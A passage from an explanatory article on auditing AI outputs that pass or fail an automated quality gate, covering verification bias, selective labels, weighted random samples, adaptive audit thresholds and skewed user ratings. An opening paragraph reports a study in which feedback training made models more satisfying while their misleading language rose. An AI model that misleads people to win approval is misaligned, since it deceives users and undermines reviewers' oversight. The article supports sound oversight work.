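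*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language that the study tracked also became more common in a test based on an online marketplace. On political questions, vague wording rose by 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. Satisfaction and misleading language can therefore rise together, but the study doesn't show that reviewers would miss more errors. None of these training studies tested selection alone. A direct test would compare how many errors people find in best-of-*n* winners and in random outputs from the same model.

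The most promising remedy is to make checking easier. Jarmak reports five experiments by Vasconcelos and others (2023) in which people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when checking took less effort or when mistakes had worse consequences. Explanations helped only when they changed the balance between that effort and those consequences. A 2024 review by Fok and Weld concluded that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together outperform either alone, unless the explanations help the person verify the answer. Most of this research predates AI agents that work for hours, so its findings may not fully apply to reviewing their output.

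In Jarmak's example, an agent changes how a program retries a failed request. A reviewer who is given the errors that trigger a retry, the maximum number of attempts and a test that simulates a failure can check the change, rather than having to trust a paragraph saying that it prevents overload. The evidence has to address the risk at hand, though, since Dissanayake's participants also had test results, and every hidden defect had passed the tests.

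## How can errors be found among outputs that nobody reviews?

The most reliable way to find errors among unreviewed outputs is to check a random sample of them. Labels from ordinary review can't replace this check, because they cover only the outputs that the system sent to reviewers. A modest sample will usually reveal a common kind of error and roughly how often it occurs. It will probably miss very rare errors, even severe ones, and it can't recover good outputs that the system has deleted.

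### Labels from one side of the threshold

In the exception-review example at the start, reviewers read the 170 outputs below the threshold and find 80 errors, so the team's records contain only errors that the gate flagged. Those records would look the same whether the 830 released outputs contained 20 errors or 200. A shortlisting team has the opposite gap, since it learns which of the candidates it read were bad but not which of the discarded ones were good.

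Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Doctors usually order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only for patients whose screening result looks abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease |
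|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. In 1983, the researchers Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction that assumes patients without a biopsy resemble those who had one after the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found disease, so about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans probably have it. One in eight biopsies after a normal scan found disease, so about 50 of the 400 patients with normal scans probably have it too. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

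*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if the test result alone decides who gets the definitive test, the share of abnormal results that turn out to be disease is unbiased. In the same way, a team that reviews every flagged output knows the error rate among flagged outputs, but it doesn't know what share of all errors the gate flags. Researchers have often overlooked this difference. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had verification bias.

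The correction is unreliable when few missed cases turn up. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found one case instead of five, the scan's corrected catch rate would have been 87%, or 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people who all had the definitive test would have been about as precise.

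Machine-learning researchers call this problem *selective labels*. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that person. Judges may also notice things that the files leave out, so released and detained defendants can differ even when their files look alike, and Begg and Greenes's assumption then fails. Lakkaraju's team worked around this by using differences between judges, since lenient judges release some people whom strict ones would detain. A gate with one fixed threshold applies the same rule to every output, so it provides no such variation unless its operators add some.

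AI evaluators still face this problem. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that they often have data only from the decision system they want to improve.

### Retraining on filtered labels

Many teams use reviewers' verdicts to retrain the quality estimator, but this corrects only the mistakes that reviewers see. Under exception review, people read low-scoring outputs, so they can correct scores that are too low but not scores that are too high. Shortlisting has the opposite problem because people read the high-scoring outputs.

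*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same loop in a proposed AI system where one component decides which actions another carries out. If the first component wrongly gives an action a low value, the system never tries it, so it never observes the outcome or corrects the value.

Retraining can also make a blind spot worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a small example, adapted here to a shortlist. Suppose every output is good, and 90% are type A and 10% type B. The estimator has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to some maximum. It scores type B at θ and type A at −θ, and people read everything that scores 0 or more. If θ starts above 0, they read only type B. Those outputs are all labelled good, so retraining raises θ to its maximum, which pushes type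 A's score as low as it can go. Everything on the shortlist is then good, but 90% of the good outputs are missing from it. If every output had been labelled, retraining would have set θ to 0 and put them all on the shortlist.

The example is deliberately extreme, because this estimator can't raise one type's score without lowering the other's. With a more flexible estimator, there would be no reason to lower type A's score, but there would be no evidence for raising it either.

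Valdrighi's team keeps the rejected cases in the training data and trains the model for the worst outcome within a plausible range for each one's chance of being good. In simulated lending, this performed almost as well as retraining with every label. But someone has to supply the range, and a range of 0% to 100%, while always correct, provides little information.

*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a safer way to retrain on an estimator's own verdicts. The method first certifies a range of scores in which the estimator's "failure" verdicts are wrong at most 10% of the time, and uses only those verdicts as new training labels. It then repeats the certification on human-labelled tasks kept out of the training data. In six trials, between 0% and 4.1% of the new labels were wrong. Because these labels come from cases the estimator already judged well, finding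 the kinds of cases it judges badly still requires human labels from other cases.

### What a random sample can tell

Suppose the exception-review team checks 100 of its 830 released outputs, chosen at random. With 20 errors among the 830, the probability that the sample contains at least one is

1 − C(810, 100)/C(830, 100) ≈ 93%.

The sample is much less reliable for estimating the number of errors than for showing that some exist. A sample like this contains 2.4 errors on average. If it contains two, the best estimate is an error rate of 2%, or about 17 errors in the pile, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, or 2 to 58 errors.

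To estimate how many errors the gate catches, the team has to combine this sample with its ordinary reviews. Simply pooling them would be misleading, because reviewers read every flagged output but only 12% of the released ones. Horvitz and Thompson's method from 1952 corrects for this by weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of inclusion:

estimated errors = ∑ *e*ᵢ/πᵢ.

The sum covers the outputs that people checked, *e*ᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that someone checks output *i*. Each flagged error counts once, and each error from the random sample counts 830/100 = 8.3 times. If the sample contains two errors, the estimated total is 80 + 16.6 = 96.6 errors, and the estimated share that the gate catches is 80/96.6, or about 83%. The true share is 80%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 80/82, or 98%.

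The method works because an error with a 12% chance of inclusion appears in 12% of possible samples and is counted as 8.3 errors (1/0.12) when it appears, so on average it counts once. An error with no chance of inclusion never appears, and no weight can correct for that. If the team exempted every output scoring above 0.95, the estimate would miss all errors in that group, however many other outputs the team checked. De-Arteaga (2018) warns that standard corrections for selection often fail on selective labels, where past decisions determine which outcomes are known, even when the records include every factor that influenced those decisions.

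Very small chances of review can also make the estimate unreliable. If an output has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked, finding an error in it adds 1,000 to the estimated number of errors. The team must also know each output's chance of being checked, which it does if a random-number generator picks the sample. It doesn't know the chance for outputs that someone opened out of curiosity or because a customer complained, so those checks can find errors but can't be weighted properly. When the chances are known, the same weights can also correct the retraining data.

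### Using scores to save labels

A quality score can make a small sample more informative even if nobody trusts it. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared several ways of doing this on human judgments of AI answers. In the simplest one, a team sorts the outputs into ten bands by score and draws a random sample from each band in proportion to its size. The estimate is then

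∑ (*N*ₕ/*N*) *ȳ*ₕ,

where *N*ₕ is the number of outputs in band *h*, *N* is the total and *ȳ*ₕ is the average human judgment in that band's sample. The score only organises the sampling, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Once the bands were in place, the best fixed correction based on the scores reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5% in the main tests. Collecting more labels in bands that looked uncertain sometimes helped more, but it backfired when the scores indicated high confidence and people's judgments varied, because those bands then got too few labels. These are also the bands where a gate misses errors, so an audit that allocates labels by the score's confidence will collect too few where they are most needed.

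Checking only the outputs on which two systems disagree has a similar weakness. In Bui and Mai's study of 48 electricity reports, rechecking the five disagreements was enough to prove that the two procedures had tied, but did not reveal that both were wrong in most of the other reports.

### Audits that move the threshold

A team can also use audit results to adjust the gate while it runs. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, set a limit α on the share of all errors that escape human review. Their basic method sends every output below the threshold to a person and spot-checks each output above it with a small probability γ. Whenever a person finds an error, the threshold changes by

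η(1 − π − α)/π,

where π is the chance that this output had of getting a check and η sets the size of the steps. Correct outputs leave the threshold where it is.

With α = 10%, γ = 5% and η = 0.01, an error below the threshold, where π is 1, lowers the threshold by 0.001, and an error found in a spot check raises it by 0.17. In the running example, the 80 errors below the threshold lower it by 0.08 in total, and spot checks find on average one of the 20 errors above it. The threshold therefore rises by about 0.09 per 1,000 outputs, and people review more. The rises and falls balance when 10% of errors escape.

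The guarantee is unusually broad. Thresholds that a team calibrates before release depend on future outputs resembling past ones, but this method needs no assumption about the outputs or the score. The outputs can change over time, and if the score is useless, the method ends up sending about 90% of them to people. The average share of errors that escape differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ)/*n*,

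where *n* is the expected number of errors. With the settings above, that is 120/*n*. After 12,000 errors the share is within one percentage point of the limit, but after 120 errors the bound means nothing. For systems with few errors, Gibbs's team offers a version that limits escaped errors as a share of all outputs. Its bound tightens with the number of outputs instead.

The team tested three versions of the method on four labelling tasks: judging the political leaning of news articles, judging views on climate change, and identifying objects in two sets of photographs. Error rates generally stayed close to the limit. The most efficient version saved the most human effort on every task, often nearly as much as the best fixed threshold someone could have picked knowing all the correct answers. However, it missed somewhat more errors than the other versions on one set of photographs. The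 proof also doesn't cover an adjustment that made this version more efficient. With that adjustment, its error rate exceeded the limit by more and more as the team made errors rarer.

The method assumes the auditor is always right. Real auditors overlook errors, and the errors above the threshold are probably harder to see. If auditors miss more of the errors above the threshold than below it, the threshold steps up too rarely and settles too low.

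### Choosing a release policy from expert judgments

Instead of adjusting a threshold in use, Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use expert judgments to choose a policy before release. In their case study, GPT-5.4-mini answered questions about financial reports. A stronger model scored each answer from 0 to 1 and gave feedback, and GPT-5.4-mini could make up to ten attempts. The error limit was 5%. These are results for four release policies on 1,000 new questions:

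| Condition for releasing an answer | Share released | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three consecutive scores of at least 0.95 | 82.1% | 7.43% |
| Five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 | 76.9% | 5.72% |
| Three consecutive scores of 1 | 1.3% | 0% |
| One score of 1 within ten attempts | 25.0% | 1.20% |

Five high scores in a row can all be wrong, because the same model produced each one and could repeat the same mistake. The 5.72% error rate is 44 errors in 769 answers. A policy with a true error rate of 5% would do that badly about one time in five, so the narrow miss may be bad luck. The more serious problem is that a team with only the scores could not tell whether its error rate was 2% or 8%.

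Cho and Sun found the last policy in the table by testing 30 combinations of a threshold and a maximum number of attempts. They gave each pilot question one of three thresholds at random and obtained a verdict on the first answer that passed. They then approved the combinations that an exact binomial test, corrected for multiple testing, showed to be below 5%, and from these chose the one that released the most answers. Benchmark answers, which the researchers had corrected, stood in for the experts.

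The method needs many judgments. It approved a policy in only 3 of 30 repetitions with 1,000 judgments, but chose the last policy in the table in 29 of 30 with 5,000. If a judgment costs as much as a review, the savings from avoided reviews cover the cost of 5,000 judgments after about 21,000 questions.

The number of judgments needed depends mostly on how far the true error rate lies below the limit. Cho and Sun prove that this number must grow with the inverse square of the margin, and that extra AI runs can't replace the judgments. In simulations, a margin of five percentage points took 600 judgments and a margin of one point took 16,300. Improving the generator can therefore reduce the number of judgments needed to certify its quality. On a harder set of financial questions, a policy had an observed error rate of 1.48%, but the method never approved it at a 5% limit with 800 judgments.

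### Feedback from users

User ratings cover outputs that no reviewer has read, but they can misrepresent how often those outputs fail, because users choose whether to respond and unhappy ones often respond more. Suppose that 80% of 10,000 conversations go well, and that 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The team receives 80 positive ratings and 200 negative ones, so only 29% of the ratings are positive.

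If the team knew the two response rates, it could weight each positive rating by 100 and each negative one by 10, which gives the correct 80%. But it can't work out those rates from the ratings alone, because it would receive the same 80 positive and 200 negative ratings if only 29% of conversations went well and every user had a 2.8% chance of responding.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested a correction on simulated feedback, with GPT-4's ratings standing in for true quality. The method groups conversations by topic, weights each topic by how common it is among all conversations, and starts from rough estimates of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. The raw feedback average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, and the corrected average by 4 to 13. Versions without good starting estimates of the response rates were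 off by 22 to 33 points, hardly better than no correction.

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that operators can read these figures from the feedback itself, but the example above suggests that this isn't always possible. In that example, staff could find out which case they were in by rating 100 random conversations, since about 80 would be good in one case and about 29 in the other.

### Rare disasters and lost discoveries

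Random audits are a poor way to find very rare errors. If 1 in 10,000 outputs contains a catastrophic mistake, a team must check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the released outputs contain ten such mistakes, an audit of 1% of those outputs has only a 10% chance of finding any. The team can check more of the outputs where a mistake would do the most harm, such as large payments, and weight the results to keep the estimate of the overall error rate correct. This helps only if someone can tell in advance which outputs are dangerous.

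Finding good outputs in a discard pile takes just as much work. In the shortlisting example, 2 of the 884 discarded candidates are good. A random sample of 100 has a 21% chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 90%, people would have to read about 600, which is most of the work the gate was supposed to save.

A small random sample can still show whether a gate rejects many good outputs. Grading a random 50 of the 488 Erdős answers that Aletheia's verifier rejected would turn up one correct answer on average if 2% were correct, and five if 10% were. That would show roughly how many correct answers the gate rejected, though it would leave most of them unidentified.

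### A practical minimum

Errors in unreviewed outputs can be found only if the system keeps those outputs. It also needs to record each output's score, the threshold, the versions of the generator and estimator, and the output's chance of being selected for human review. Storage usually costs far less than review. With these records, a team can also rescore old outputs with a new estimator and read the ones that have moved across the threshold.

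The team should draw a random sample from each side of the threshold, without excluding any scores, and mix the two so that reviewers can't tell which side an output came from. In most cases, the only extra work is checking the outputs that would otherwise go unreviewed. A hundred of these checks will reveal an error rate of a few percent, but showing that the rate is below 1% takes several hundred.

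Finally, the method used to judge the sample should be unrelated to the score that selected the outputs, to avoid metric interference. A person can check the sample against the source document, or the results can be recalculated from the original data.
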